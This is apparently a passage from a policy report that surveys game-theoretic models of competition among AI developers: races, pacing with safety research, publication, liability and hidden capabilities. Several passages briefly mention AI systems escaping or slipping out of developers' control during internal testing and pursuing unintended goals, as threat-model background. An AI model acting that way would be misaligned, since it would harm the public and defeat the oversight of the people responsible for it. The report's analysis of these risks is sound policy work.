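Each firm earns more by waiting if the other waits (22.5 against 21.5) and more by releasing early if the other does (17.5 against 13.5). There are two equilibria, and both firms earn more in the one where they wait. Choi and colleagues call the other, where both release early, a race driven by FOMO, or fear of missing out. The firms' tests catch any danger if both wait, but there is a disaster 55 per cent of the time if both release early.

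Fear of missing out arises here because a firm that releases early and alone bears the whole expected loss in the first period, while two firms that both release early share it. This sharing is plausible for ordinary accidents, which occur in proportion to sales, but less plausible for a disaster that either system could cause by itself.

Whether the firms race depends on the size of the first mover's advantage. If the first mover keeps 80 per cent of the market, each firm releases early whatever the other does, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. Both wait if the share is 60 per cent, again whatever the other does. Similar technology also encourages racing in this example. If the safety of the two systems were independent, both firms would wait even with a first-mover share of 70 per cent, because the two systems would be less likely to both turn out safe and compete with each other.

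Now suppose the two systems are still either both safe or both unsafe, but the chance that they are unsafe is 60 per cent, beta testing catches only three-quarters of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6.9, 6.9 | 16, 4 |
| **A releases early** | 4, 16 | 10, 10 |

Each firm now does better by waiting, whatever the other does. An early release would show both firms for certain whether the technology was safe, which their tests cannot do, but each wants the other to be the one to release early and bear the loss if the technology fails. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which waiting is the equivalent of defecting, so both firms wait and earn 6.9 each, although they would earn 10 each if both released early.

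Competition makes disaster less likely in this case. If the firms coordinated, they would release early, and a disaster would follow 60 per cent of the time. When they compete, a disaster occurs only if the technology is unsafe and at least one of the two tests misses the danger, which happens about 26 per cent of the time.

Choi and colleagues call this outcome insufficient entry because fewer firms release early than would maximise profit. More early releases wouldn't necessarily be better for society, though. The researchers show that when the harm from a disaster is large enough, welfare is highest if neither firm releases early, provided that later benefits and losses don't count for much more than earlier ones.

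As the danger rises, the model passes through three regimes. When the firm's liability equals one period's profit, both periods count equally and the first mover keeps 70 per cent of the market, they are:

- **Race to the bottom:** the chance that a system is unsafe is between 50 and about 58 per cent. Competing firms may both release early when they would jointly prefer to wait.
- **Insufficient entry:** the chance is between about 58 and 73 per cent. Competing firms may hold back when they would jointly prefer an early release.
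- **No distortion:** the chance is above 73 per cent. Neither firm releases early, whether they compete or coordinate.

Whether a distortion occurs within its range depends on how good the tests are and how similar the systems are. The percentages are high because liability in the example is no higher than one period's profit. If liability were nine times that profit, releasing an untested system would lose money on average once the chance of danger passed 10 per cent.

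The regimes also depend on the assumption that when there are two equilibria, the firms reach the one that is better for them. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can drive firms to race even in the range of insufficient entry, where the conditions are right for caution.

The firms may hold back even if neither can learn from the other's release. If a rival goes first and its system fails, the rival leaves the market and the firm that waited can have all the customers. Choi and colleagues find that this incentive to wait can also result in too little entry, mainly when going first brings little advantage.

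They also find that if competition reduces the profit from each customer, every incentive to release early weakens, as the argument about a shrinking prize would suggest. But in part of the race-to-the-bottom regime, the firms' joint incentive to release early weakens more than each firm's incentive to get in first. Firms therefore race against their joint interest under a wider range of conditions.

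In the model, the firm that waits can free-ride on its rival's test because it bears none of the losses from a disaster and can change its plans afterwards. That assumption fits dangers that first show up in limited accidents, but not a first failure that destroys both companies. The model also compares two competing firms with the same two firms acting together, so it doesn't establish that adding a third firm would make the others more patient.

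### A cautious public developer

The newcomer could be slower than the companies already racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include cautious public entry among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments. A UChicago Harris summary describes this as a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed. The project might reach AGI safely, and it might encourage private competitors to be more careful. The summary also reports that Switzerland is advancing a similar approach.

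The simplified race described earlier shows how these two effects can differ. When chips are plentiful, an ordinary third firm raises both the share of chips used for speed and the risk of disaster from 20 to 25 per cent. Suppose instead that the third developer is a public project that has as many chips as each firm and always uses 5 per cent of them for speed.

If a safe public success is worth nothing to the private firms, they treat the project as one more competitor and raise their speed share slightly, to 21 per cent. The risk still falls, but only to 19.3 per cent, because the project is so slow that it wins only about one race in ten. Giving the project four times as many chips would raise its chance of winning to about 31 per cent and cut the risk to about 17 per cent.

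The firms have less reason to hurry if they would also benefit from a public success. Suppose a public success is worth half as much to each firm as winning the race, perhaps because the government would license the technology to everyone. Their speed share then falls to 19 per cent, and the risk falls to about 17 per cent even if the project has no extra chips. In this example, the firms slow down only if a safe public success is worth at least a little over a quarter as much to them as their own.

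Gan gives another reason to doubt that rivals will automatically follow a cautious developer. Suppose N labs work at the same pace and one slows down slightly. The others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each lab's stake, and speed up if it is worth less. The threshold is three times the stake with three labs and fifteen times with five. Gan's result concerns an existing lab that changes its behaviour, not a newcomer, but it suggests that a cautious lab may have less influence on its rivals when there are more of them.

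A public project would also have to stay cautious. Its managers and political sponsors might not want to let private companies win, and if the project gave in to that pressure, it would become the ordinary third competitor in the example.

### Publishing every finding

Labs in Gan's model slow to their joint pace if they all publish their capability findings immediately. When labs have separate frontiers, a lab's extra research brings its own arrival forward by the full number of months saved, but the lab counts only one Nth of the added hazard. When they share a frontier, each lab does only one Nth of the total research, so its extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by only one Nth as much. This reduces the lab's benefit in the same proportion as the hazard it counts, so the lab weighs the two as the whole industry would. It accepts another month of delay whenever the reduction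 in hazard is greater than the monthly discount rate, r.

In Gan's calibration, publication lowers the risk to 6 per cent, the same as under a common rule. Removing only the prize for speed would leave it at 12 per cent.

The condition for a shared frontier doesn't include the number of labs, so a newcomer that publishes all its findings and uses everyone else's would change neither the pace nor the risk. It could lower the risk only by helping to turn a closed race into an open one. Choi and colleagues favour public support for open-source and open-weight AI (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), partly for the related reason that cheaper alternatives to private systems reduce the first mover's advantage.

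Gan identifies three practical failures:

- **Delay:** a lab that publishes late keeps a head start in the meantime. With the calibrated contest, a six-month lead would multiply its odds of winning against a rival by about 1.6.
- **Secrecy:** research that labs keep outside the shared frontier gives them a private reason to speed up again.
- **Foreign rivals:** published findings also reach developers in other countries, which may not publish their own. Gan's model leaves out this effect.

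Full publication would work by removing labs' leads, but that would also make it hard to sustain, because a lab that secretly held back one important discovery could be the only one ahead. Gan doesn't claim that labs would stay transparent without enforcement. The model also covers only the danger of AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, not the danger that somebody might deliberately use published research to cause harm.

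### Competing to be safest

Rivalry would be much less worrying if developers won customers by being safer. People often call this a race to the top. According to *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one of the main uncertainties in choosing between one project and several is whether such races would outweigh races to the bottom.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that "for many accident types, fierce competition should induce considerable safety investment." Safety is often hard to separate from product quality. A company choosing a coding assistant, for instance, will avoid one that might delete its files. A developer that fixes the problem gains customers, so its rivals have to fix it too.

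This works when the buyer would suffer the harm and can tell which product is safer. Even then, more rivals don't necessarily make each product safer. Suppose customers divide their business in proportion to what each developer spends on safety. The basic contest then applies to safety instead of speed, so adding developers raises the industry's total safety spending but lowers each developer's. The extra spending helps most if developers share their safety research. If each system is only as safe as its own developer makes it, customers are less protected in a market with five developers than in one with two.

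Insurers could reward safety when buyers can't judge it. An insurer that could measure the danger would charge a careful developer less, but the discount would reflect only losses that the developer would otherwise have to pay. Suppose a disaster would cause losses of 1,000 and a developer is insured for 10. A precaution that makes the disaster one percentage point less likely saves society 10 on average but lowers the fair premium by only 0.1, so the developer has almost no financial reason to take it.

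Higher liability would help, though it wouldn't have to cover the whole loss. Choi and colleagues find that a single firm's release decision matches society's interest when the ratio of the harm others bear to the firm's liability equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. If consumers gain three times as much as the firm earns, for example, the firm should pay a quarter of the total harm. In a large enough disaster, even a quarter would be more than any company could pay. Liability set at this level would still leave the first mover's advantage in place, so two firms could race when doing so is against their joint interest.

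Regulators can reward safety more directly by deciding which systems may go on sale. If approval depended on a demanding test, a developer that did more safety work might reach the market sooner. Choi and colleagues suggest regulation based on risk assessment, such as the European Union's AI Act, for cases where policymakers can do little about first-mover advantages or fear of missing out. A lenient test would give developers much less incentive to work on safety, since every developer could pass it and then compete on speed.

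The main reply to the hopeful view is that customers don't pay to protect other people. A customer may pay more for an assistant that makes fewer mistakes, but gets little personal benefit from precautions against the same model escaping during an internal test. Those precautions benefit everyone, including the customers of less careful companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes ordinary accidents from catastrophes in this way, and argues that frontier companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to deal with catastrophic risks. It cites a growing number of reports that leading firms are rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

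Competition can also work against safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how companies that match one another's cuts to safety testing could all invest less in safety than they would like, without much changing their positions in the race.

A company's good intentions may not be enough to resist this. Choi and colleagues note that Anthropic is known for its strong commitment to safety, but they also quote the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, a former safety researcher there, who wrote in February 2026 that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". One person's account doesn't show how often the company gave in, but it suggests that commercial rewards for safety had not removed those pressures.

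Developers' public requests also suggest that the market doesn't yet reward enough caution. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race they can't safely slow on their own, and are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. A company that expected to gain customers by being slower and safer would have less need to ask for this. Companies may have other reasons for wanting rules, so these requests don't prove that competition on safety has failed.

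Safer methods may also encourage developers to go faster. Gan supposes that every lab must devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety, five times the baseline. Three racing labs respond by putting all of the remaining 75 per cent into capability research, up from 50 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, but it would fall to about 4 per cent if the labs also coordinated their speed. Competition that rewarded safety work but not a slower pace would miss most of that possible reduction.

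## The case that the equilibrium matters more than the number of developers

The same two developers could either race or hold back in the small coordination game with a 30 per cent hazard and in the race that Choi and colleagues attribute to fear of missing out. The risk therefore depends on what developers expect of one another and how quickly they would notice a change, as well as on how many there are. Fudenberg and Koh study this in two 2026 papers. In the earlier, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it can change speed at any time.

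### How far a race goes when firms can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The hazard depends only on the frontier and never falls as the frontier advances. It comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends once both firms stop, and they keep earning from what they have built.

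A firm deciding whether to continue for another month has to compare the percentage by which the month's progress would raise its future profits with the chance that a disaster that month would wipe them out. If the progress would raise profits by 5 per cent and the risk is 3 per cent, a firm whose rival has already stopped will continue. It will stop once the risk is as large as the gain.

The ceiling on the race is the point at which this happens for a firm level with its rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier never passes this ceiling if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At the ceiling, a firm left racing alone would rather stop. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, because the other will see this and stop too. Both prefer that to continuing, so neither goes further.

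The same reasoning works for more firms. With five at the ceiling, the last one would stop if the other four had. The fourth knows that the fifth would follow it, the third knows that the fourth and fifth would follow, and so on back to the first. This works only if each firm can see every stop and trusts every rival to follow the same logic.

The ceiling is still further than the firms would go if they decided jointly. When a firm weighs its gain against the hazard, it treats its rival's technology as fixed, but the rival is also advancing, which takes away some of that gain. Both would earn more if they stopped together somewhat earlier, but this isn't an equilibrium because each would want to continue for a while after seeing the other stop. In equilibrium, either both firms reach the ceiling, or one stops early and the other goes further but stops short of the ceiling.

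### Why rivalry doesn't end the race early

In every equilibrium, the frontier also has a lower bound. It gets at least as far as the point where a firm would stop if its rival were stuck at the start. When the last firm is deciding whether to stop, its rival has usually made some progress, and under the complementarity assumption, that progress can't weaken the last firm's incentive to continue.

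This weakens the hope that rivals might frighten one another into stopping very early. Good information and mutual trust can keep the race below its ceiling, but competition can't bring it below this floor. But the result depends on the complementarity assumption. If a rival's progress made a firm's own progress less valuable, the last firm might stop sooner.

Fudenberg and Koh call the firm in this benchmark a monopolist, which is misleading because it still has a rival. The rival's technology stays at its starting level, but the leading firm can win over the rival's customers, which a firm without any rival could not do.

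One of the paper's examples shows how much this matters. Each firm competes for a prize that grows at rate β as its own technology advances. The firm's share of the prize depends on its lead, and γ measures how strongly. Advancing raises profit at a rate of β + γ/2 if two firms are level, and at a rate of β + γ/(e^(γt) + 1) for a leader at technology t whose rival is stuck at zero. A firm with no rival already has the whole prize, so its rate is only β. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ.

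With β at 0.3, γ at 1, κ at 0.4 and λ₀ at 0.2, values from the paper's charts, a firm without rivals would stop at a technology level of 1.0, where the cumulative probability of disaster is 22 per cent. A firm facing a rival stuck at the start would stop at 1.9, where the probability is 44 per cent. The ceiling for two firms is 3.5, where the probability is 78 per cent. So even the best possible equilibrium for two firms carries about twice the risk of a true monopoly in this example.

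The bounds can be much closer together. In another of the paper's examples, where better technology lowers a firm's production costs, the floor and ceiling are 0.51 and 0.59. A true monopolist facing the same demand and hazard would stop immediately.

### The ceiling with more than two firms

The paper works through the prize example for two firms only, but it is easy to extend as an illustration. When n firms are level, each has 1/n of the prize and gains at a rate of β + γ(1 − 1/n) from advancing. The ceiling is therefore

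(1/κ) log((β + γ(1 − 1/n))/λ₀).

With the same values as before, this gives:

| Firms | Ceiling | Probability of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 85% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 89% |

The added firms create no hazard of their own here, because the hazard depends only on the frontier. They still raise the ceiling, because a firm with a smaller share has more customers to gain. The ceiling would never pass 4.7, however many firms there were, and most of the increase comes with the second firm, as in Gan's version with a fixed hazard for each lab.

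An added firm can have a much larger effect if the hazard doesn't grow. Suppose the hazard stays at 0.9. Two level firms gain 0.8 from advancing, so they stop at once. Three gain 0.97, which is more than the hazard however far they go, so they keep advancing as long as they stay level.

Two features of the hazard also help to stop the race. One is that the danger ends when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that stays dangerous after development ends. Stopping would then prevent only the *increase* in the hazard, so a severe but constant hazard would give firms no reason to stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount everywhere would even prolong the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect. In the two-firm prize example, the loss from continuing would never exceed 0.4, while the gain would stay at 0.8, so two level firms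 would never want to stop.

The other feature is that a firm just behind the frontier adds no danger. The paper conjectures that if such a firm did add danger, a firm that stopped would make the race safer for the others and might encourage them to go on for longer.

### When firms are slow to notice

AI companies don't announce every change in their research plans, so a rival might take months to learn that a company has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting the news that a firm has stopped reach its rival after a random delay. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped falls behind, and its rival's continued work still poses a danger.

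If we read the rates in the paper's example as annual, firms discount the future at 10 per cent, and racing carries a constant hazard of 1, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 per cent, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25 per cent. If both firms stop now, each can expect the equivalent of 10 years of current profits. If both race until a disaster comes, each can expect 1.18 years' worth. A firm that stops while its rival races on can expect 0.74 years' worth.

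Both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. But if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, racing for ever is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expected its rival to race until it noticed a stop would lose by stopping first. The threshold is this long because the danger is so extreme that racing is almost worthless. It falls as firms become less patient, to three years if they discount the future at 50 per cent. It also falls as progress becomes more profitable, and rises with the hazard.

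When news travels faster than this, the firms don't race forever in any equilibrium of the example. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, so they may both wait too long. But a firm that keeps racing gains an advantage only until it learns that its rival has stopped, and every extra month of racing harms both, so faster news reduces the reward for holding out. The paper shows that, under some further conditions, the average overshoot past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in news.

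### When firms doubt each other

A firm might also worry that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but it could also be a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary. Each firm in the model knows only the probability that its rival is rational. The table below uses the same example with an average delay of two years and gives payoffs in years of current profits.

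| The firm's choice | A rational rival's plan | Payoff if the rival is rational | Payoff if it never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | Stop now | 10 | 0.74 |
| Race until it sees the rival stop | Stop now | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stop now | Stop after seeing the firm stop | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Race on | Stop after seeing the firm stop | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Suppose that rational firms expect each other to stop today. A firm could do as expected, or it could keep racing until it had confirmation. Stopping today earns 4.55 more if the rival is rational and 0.44 less if it isn't, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a rational rival is at least 9 per cent. If each firm instead waits for the other to move, going first gains only 2.07 over racing on, and the required chance rises to 17 per cent. This gives three zones of trust:

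- **Below 9 per cent:** neither firm ever stops, in any equilibrium.
- **Between 9 and 17 per cent:** rational firms may stop at once or race for ever, depending on which they expect of each other.
- **Above 17 per cent:** a firm would stop first if its rival seemed likely enough to hold out, so two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever. If each thinks there is an even chance that the other is rational, the probability that they do is at most 4.4 per cent.

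The percentages are low because racing is worth so little in this example that even a small chance of cooperation justifies the risk. The time limit was long for the same reason.

Better monitoring can make matters worse before it improves them. The sooner a firm can learn whether its rival has stopped, the less it loses by racing until it knows, but if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops. Suppose two firms each think there is about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, they can still agree to stop together, because confirmation would come too late to be worth waiting for. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather wait, so racing is the only equilibrium. If it takes less than about seven months, a firm can accept the risk of stopping first, because a rational rival would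 soon notice and follow.

Even with instant news, firms still need some trust in each other. In this example, they race to disaster if each believes there is less than about a 5 per cent chance that the other is rational.

### Keeping pace with safety

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down enough for safety research and institutions to catch up, and the heads of several other AI companies supported him. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. They drop the assumption that stopping is permanent, so firms can threaten to restart. Such threats could sustain a race beyond the earlier ceiling, or hold firms well below it.

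Two firms each choose a speed between zero and a common maximum, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed below the firms' maximum. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is positive and never falls as the gap widens. If the frontier is already above the threshold, the danger remains even if both firms pause, until the threshold catches up.

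The following rates are a tenth of those in one of the paper's examples, so that they can pass for annual figures. Firms discount the future at 30 per cent. Developing at full speed raises a firm's profits at 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 per cent. Safety advances at half the maximum speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains 10 per cent a year from its own extra progress and loses 5 per cent because of its rival's. Suppose for simplicity that the hazard is constant above the threshold. There are three regions:

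- **Only racing, with a hazard below 5 per cent a year:** the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Either can secure at least the racing payoff by going at full speed, so nothing can hold them to a slower pace for good.
- **Both, between 5 and 10 per cent:** the firms earn more by pacing together, but a firm whose rival always races still does better by racing.
- **Only pacing, above 10 per cent:** a firm that leads such a rival would rather slow down for a while. It gives up 10 per cent a year in profit growth to avoid a greater risk of losing everything, so permanent racing from every starting point is no longer an equilibrium.

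If the hazard rises with distance, the analysis instead uses the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. This effective hazard is 9 per cent in one of the paper's examples, scaled in the same way. A firm with a small lead expects its rival to race whatever happens. It can expect 3.40 years of current profits if it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, and 3.45 if it races straight away, so it races. It would slow down if it expected the two firms to pace together once they were level.

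In the pacing equilibrium, firms slow down only in some situations. With a constant hazard of 7.5 per cent, two level firms above the threshold pause only if safety will catch up within about ten months. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because pausing would leave them exposed to the danger without the growth. Pacing is therefore easier to begin before the frontier has moved far beyond what safety research can handle.

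### What moves the boundaries

Faster safety progress favours pacing because it leaves less to gain by racing. With the hazard at 7.5 per cent a year and the other rates as before, the equilibrium changes as follows:

| Speed of safety, as a share of maximum development speed | Pacing possible above a hazard of | Permanent racing possible up to | At a hazard of 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 16% | Only racing |
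| 50% | 5% | 10% | Both |
| 80% | 2% | 4% | Only pacing |

Fudenberg and Koh also find that a higher hazard favours pacing, so a moderately dangerous technology may cause more harm than a very dangerous one. With safety at half speed, firms race if the hazard is 4 per cent a year, and face a 33 per cent chance of disaster over ten years. If the hazard is 7.5 per cent a year, they might pace and face no risk.

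Patience helps if the hazard grows during the race, because patient firms care more about the later, more dangerous years. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change the boundaries. Very fast safety progress doesn't always rule out racing. When the hazard grows in proportion to the frontier's distance from the threshold, and grows slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety can almost keep up with firms at full speed.

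The boundaries also show that fiercer rivalry could make cooperation easier. If each firm lost 15 per cent a year to its rival's progress instead of 10, the lower boundary would drop from 5 to 2.5 per cent, because racing together would be worth less. The upper boundary would stay at 10 per cent. Firms could then hold back in more situations, but permanent racing would still be possible wherever it was before.

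The threat of a permanent race can make both firms keep pace with safety. Each firm keeps pace as long as neither has departed from the plan, and both race forever once either does. The threat is credible in the middle region because each firm would want to race if the other did. It also works for a much wider class of profit functions, provided that racing is still worthwhile after a firm departs from the plan.

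The outcome the firms prefer isn't always the safest, though. If they value future profits enough, both can sometimes earn more by taking turns pushing into the danger zone than by pacing. Everyone else would then face a risk that pacing would have avoided.

### Hidden capabilities

Companies often use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which a rival can't see the capability. A firm that secretly accelerates builds up a lead during the delay and keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

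In the annual example, with safety at half speed, racing is an equilibrium whatever the delay. At a hazard of 7.5 per cent, firms can also sustain pacing, but only if the delay is less than about two years and eight months. The limit is about ten months at a hazard of 6 per cent and about six years at 9 per cent. Below 5 per cent no delay is short enough, and at 10 per cent or more firms can sustain pacing however long the delay.

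The paper suggests that companies could commit to revealing progress before deployment, for instance by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that assesses frontier models. In this model, a shorter delay before firms learn what their rivals are doing never makes pacing harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, quicker news could at first destroy cooperation, because firms in that earlier model had to stop permanently and feared that their rivals might never follow. Firms that can speed up again and have no such doubts about each other have less reason to insist on confirmation before they slow down.

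The assumption that models pose no danger before deployment is less convincing. A company could lose control of a system during testing, and a longer delay before deployment would then expose its rivals for more time to a danger they couldn't see.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who describe AI as an arms race assume that each side would want to race even if the other held back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

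*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, challenges the assumption with a simple game. Each side either builds superintelligent AI or holds back. If neither builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. A side that wins and keeps control of its AI gains W, and the other side loses the same amount. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner loses control with probability q, and both sides then lose D. The expected payoffs are:

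- **Building alone:** (1 − q)W − qD
- **Both building:** −qD
- **Letting the other side build alone:** −(1 − q)W − qD

If the other side is building, it is always better to build too. If the other side is holding back, building pays only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means when q is below W/(W + D). With W at 100 and D at 900, the threshold is 10 per cent. One side's payoffs on either side of it are:

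| Who builds | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| This side only | 50 | −100 |
| Both | −45 | −180 |
| The other side only | −140 | −260 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent and a stag hunt, a type of coordination game, when it is 20 per cent. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold between the two games is only 1 per cent.

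The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, he says, but building a dangerous AI and setting it off are the same act, so a country that held back couldn't retaliate. He concludes that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well over 50 per cent. In the essay's game, his conclusion holds only if winning is as good as catastrophe is bad. The fear of losing doesn't affect the threshold, although it makes each side want more assurance before holding back.

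The number of rivals doesn't affect the threshold either, if the value of winning stays the same. A lone builder faces the same gamble whether one rival is holding back or four are. But in the small game described earlier, a third developer made pacing unstable by reducing each developer's share of the prize. An added rival therefore weakens an agreement to slow down, under which companies keep competing, more than it weakens an agreement not to build at all. More rivals would still make it harder to be sure that everyone will comply. If each of four rivals had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four would do so would be about 66 per cent.

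One good objection in the essay's comments was that the benefit of winning might equal or exceed the harm of a catastrophe, since the winner could use vast resources to pursue its own values. Fast progress might even let the head of a company live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If W is as large as D, the threshold is 50 per cent, as Ash claimed. The author replied that most decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be.

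The same reader doubted that losing would be so terrible, since a rival with similar values would probably not destroy the losing side. Making the loss smaller leaves the threshold unchanged, but when the danger is very low, both sides may prefer racing to holding back, and an agreement to hold back would then benefit neither. In the example, if the loss from losing is only half as large as the gain from winning, this happens when q is below 2.7 per cent.

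The author also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, but acknowledges in the discussion that the loser's might too. If the loser's AI can also cause one, holding back can become the only equilibrium when the hazard is high enough, which in the small game means above 33⅓ per cent.

The essay's title is too strong, because its own game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever the danger is low enough compared with the rewards. But the essay does show that developers can't assume they are in one. Grace (2026) makes the related point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good for a developer, even from a selfish point of view. Companies are moving quickly, but that doesn't prove that doing so is good for them.

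### Two firms and no prediction

Fudenberg and Koh analyse two firms in both papers, and the essay also has two sides. They explicitly extend only the argument for the ceiling to more firms. They don't work out how much trust three firms would need, or whether a leader would slow down if two rivals were chasing it instead of one.

The models also don't predict whether firms will race or pace when both are equilibria. In the annual example with a hazard of 7.5 per cent, the probability of disaster over ten years is zero if the firms pace and 53 per cent if they race. Adding a rival might change the firms' expectations enough to move them from one equilibrium to the other, but a two-firm model can't show which way they would move.

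## Whether developers' efforts are strategic complements

Suppose a new company begins training frontier models at full speed. The existing developers might speed up to protect their position, or slow down because they now have less chance of winning. Speeding up would add to whatever danger the newcomer brings, while slowing down would offset part of it. In an economic model, one property of the developers' payoffs determines which response occurs.

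### Testing for complements

A developer's payoff is u(x, y), where x is its own effort and y is a rival's. The derivative ∂u/∂x is the return on a little more effort. The cross-derivative, ∂²u/∂x∂y, measures how that return changes when the rival does a little more. The efforts are strategic complements if the cross-derivative is positive and strategic substitutes if it is negative.

In the basic contest, a developer that spends x against a rival's y has a payoff of Vx/(x + y) − x, and the cross-derivative is V(x − y)/(x + y)³. This is positive for the developer that spends more, so it raises its spending when its rival does. It is negative for the developer that spends less, which cuts its spending when the leader spends more. With three or more identical developers, y is the others' combined spending and always exceeds x, so their efforts are substitutes in equilibrium.

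If developers can only race or pace, their efforts are strategic complements when a developer gains more from racing if its rival races than if its rival paces. In the small game with a stake and a prize of 100, a developer gains 50 − 200p by switching from pacing to racing if its rival paces, and 50 − 200p + 150p² if its rival races. The difference, 150p², is positive at any hazard. A developer has less to lose by racing when its rival races too, because the rival might destroy everything anyway.

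Efforts are therefore complements at hazards of both 10 and 30 per cent, although only the 30 per cent hazard gives two equilibria. A company could be right that its competitors' speed pushes it to go faster, even if no slow equilibrium exists.

Complementarity has to be strong to produce several equilibria. *Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives 2007) shows that a player's best response must somewhere rise by more than one point for each point that average effort rises. Weaker complementarity still amplifies changes. Suppose something makes every developer want to add 5 points of effort. If each also adds half a point for every point that average effort rises, they end up adding 10 points. If each adds 0.8 of a point, they end up adding 25. A slowdown is amplified in the same way.

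The result can also depend on how the modeller measures payoffs and effort. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) discusses a patent race that fails the test on ordinary payoffs but passes it on their logarithms. Passing on logarithms is enough, because the choice that maximises a payoff also maximises its logarithm. The paper's arms race model passes if effort means a country's stock of weapons, but not if it means what the country adds each year. Similarly, a lab might respond to the capability a rival has built up but not to the rival's current speed.

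### Adding a rival when efforts are complements

Game theorists call a game supermodular if no player's return on effort falls when the others do more. If each player makes several decisions at once, such as how many chips to buy and how many researchers to hire, doing more of one also mustn't lower the return on another. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* credits Topkis (1979) and Vives (1990) with the classic results on the equilibria of these games.

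Milgrom and Roberts prove that every game with strategic complements has a lowest and a highest equilibrium, and that a change that raises every player's return on effort can't lower either one.

If every developer starts with no effort and repeatedly chooses its best response to the others' latest choices, each increase encourages further increases, and efforts rise until they settle at the lowest equilibrium. If every developer starts at maximum effort instead, efforts fall until they settle at the highest equilibrium.

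Before another developer joins, the game is the same as one in which that developer exists but can make no effort. Once it can choose its effort freely, the existing developers face at least as much rival effort in every round as they did without it, so they never choose less. Both the lowest and the highest equilibrium are therefore at least as high as before.

For example, suppose a developer without rivals would choose an effort of 10, and each developer adds to this a quarter of its rivals' combined effort. If that combined effort reaches 60, a developer fears being left behind and adds another 50. Effort can't exceed 100.

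| Developers | Effort of each when pacing | Total | Effort of each when racing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 80 | 160 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | No such equilibrium | – | 100 | 400 |

Adding a third developer more than doubles total effort if the industry stays in the pacing equilibrium, and nearly doubles it if the industry stays in the racing equilibrium. Total effort falls only if the industry switches from racing to pacing when the third developer enters, which lowers the total from 160 to 60. With a fourth developer, pacing is no longer possible, because each developer's rivals would together exert enough effort to set off the jump.

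Ordinary adjustment wouldn't lead the three developers to pace themselves. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) examines how the equilibria players can reach depend on where they start. If the two existing developers are each at an effort of 80 when the third arrives, they have no reason to slow down. The newcomer faces a combined effort of 160 and raises its own to 100, and the others then raise theirs. To start pacing, all three would have to change their expectations of one another at about the same time. They would have a motive, since Milgrom and Roberts's results imply that every player prefers the lowest equilibrium when each is worse off the harder the others try.

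The argument assumes that a newcomer that makes no effort leaves everyone else's payoffs unchanged. But a company could do no frontier research and still sell cheap AI products that shrink the prize, which might lead the others to slow down. In the small game, a third developer that paced would still get a third of the prize when everyone paced, which made racing alone more attractive to the other two. In both cases, the newcomer changes the others' payoffs directly, so the supermodular result no longer determines whether effort will rise or fall.

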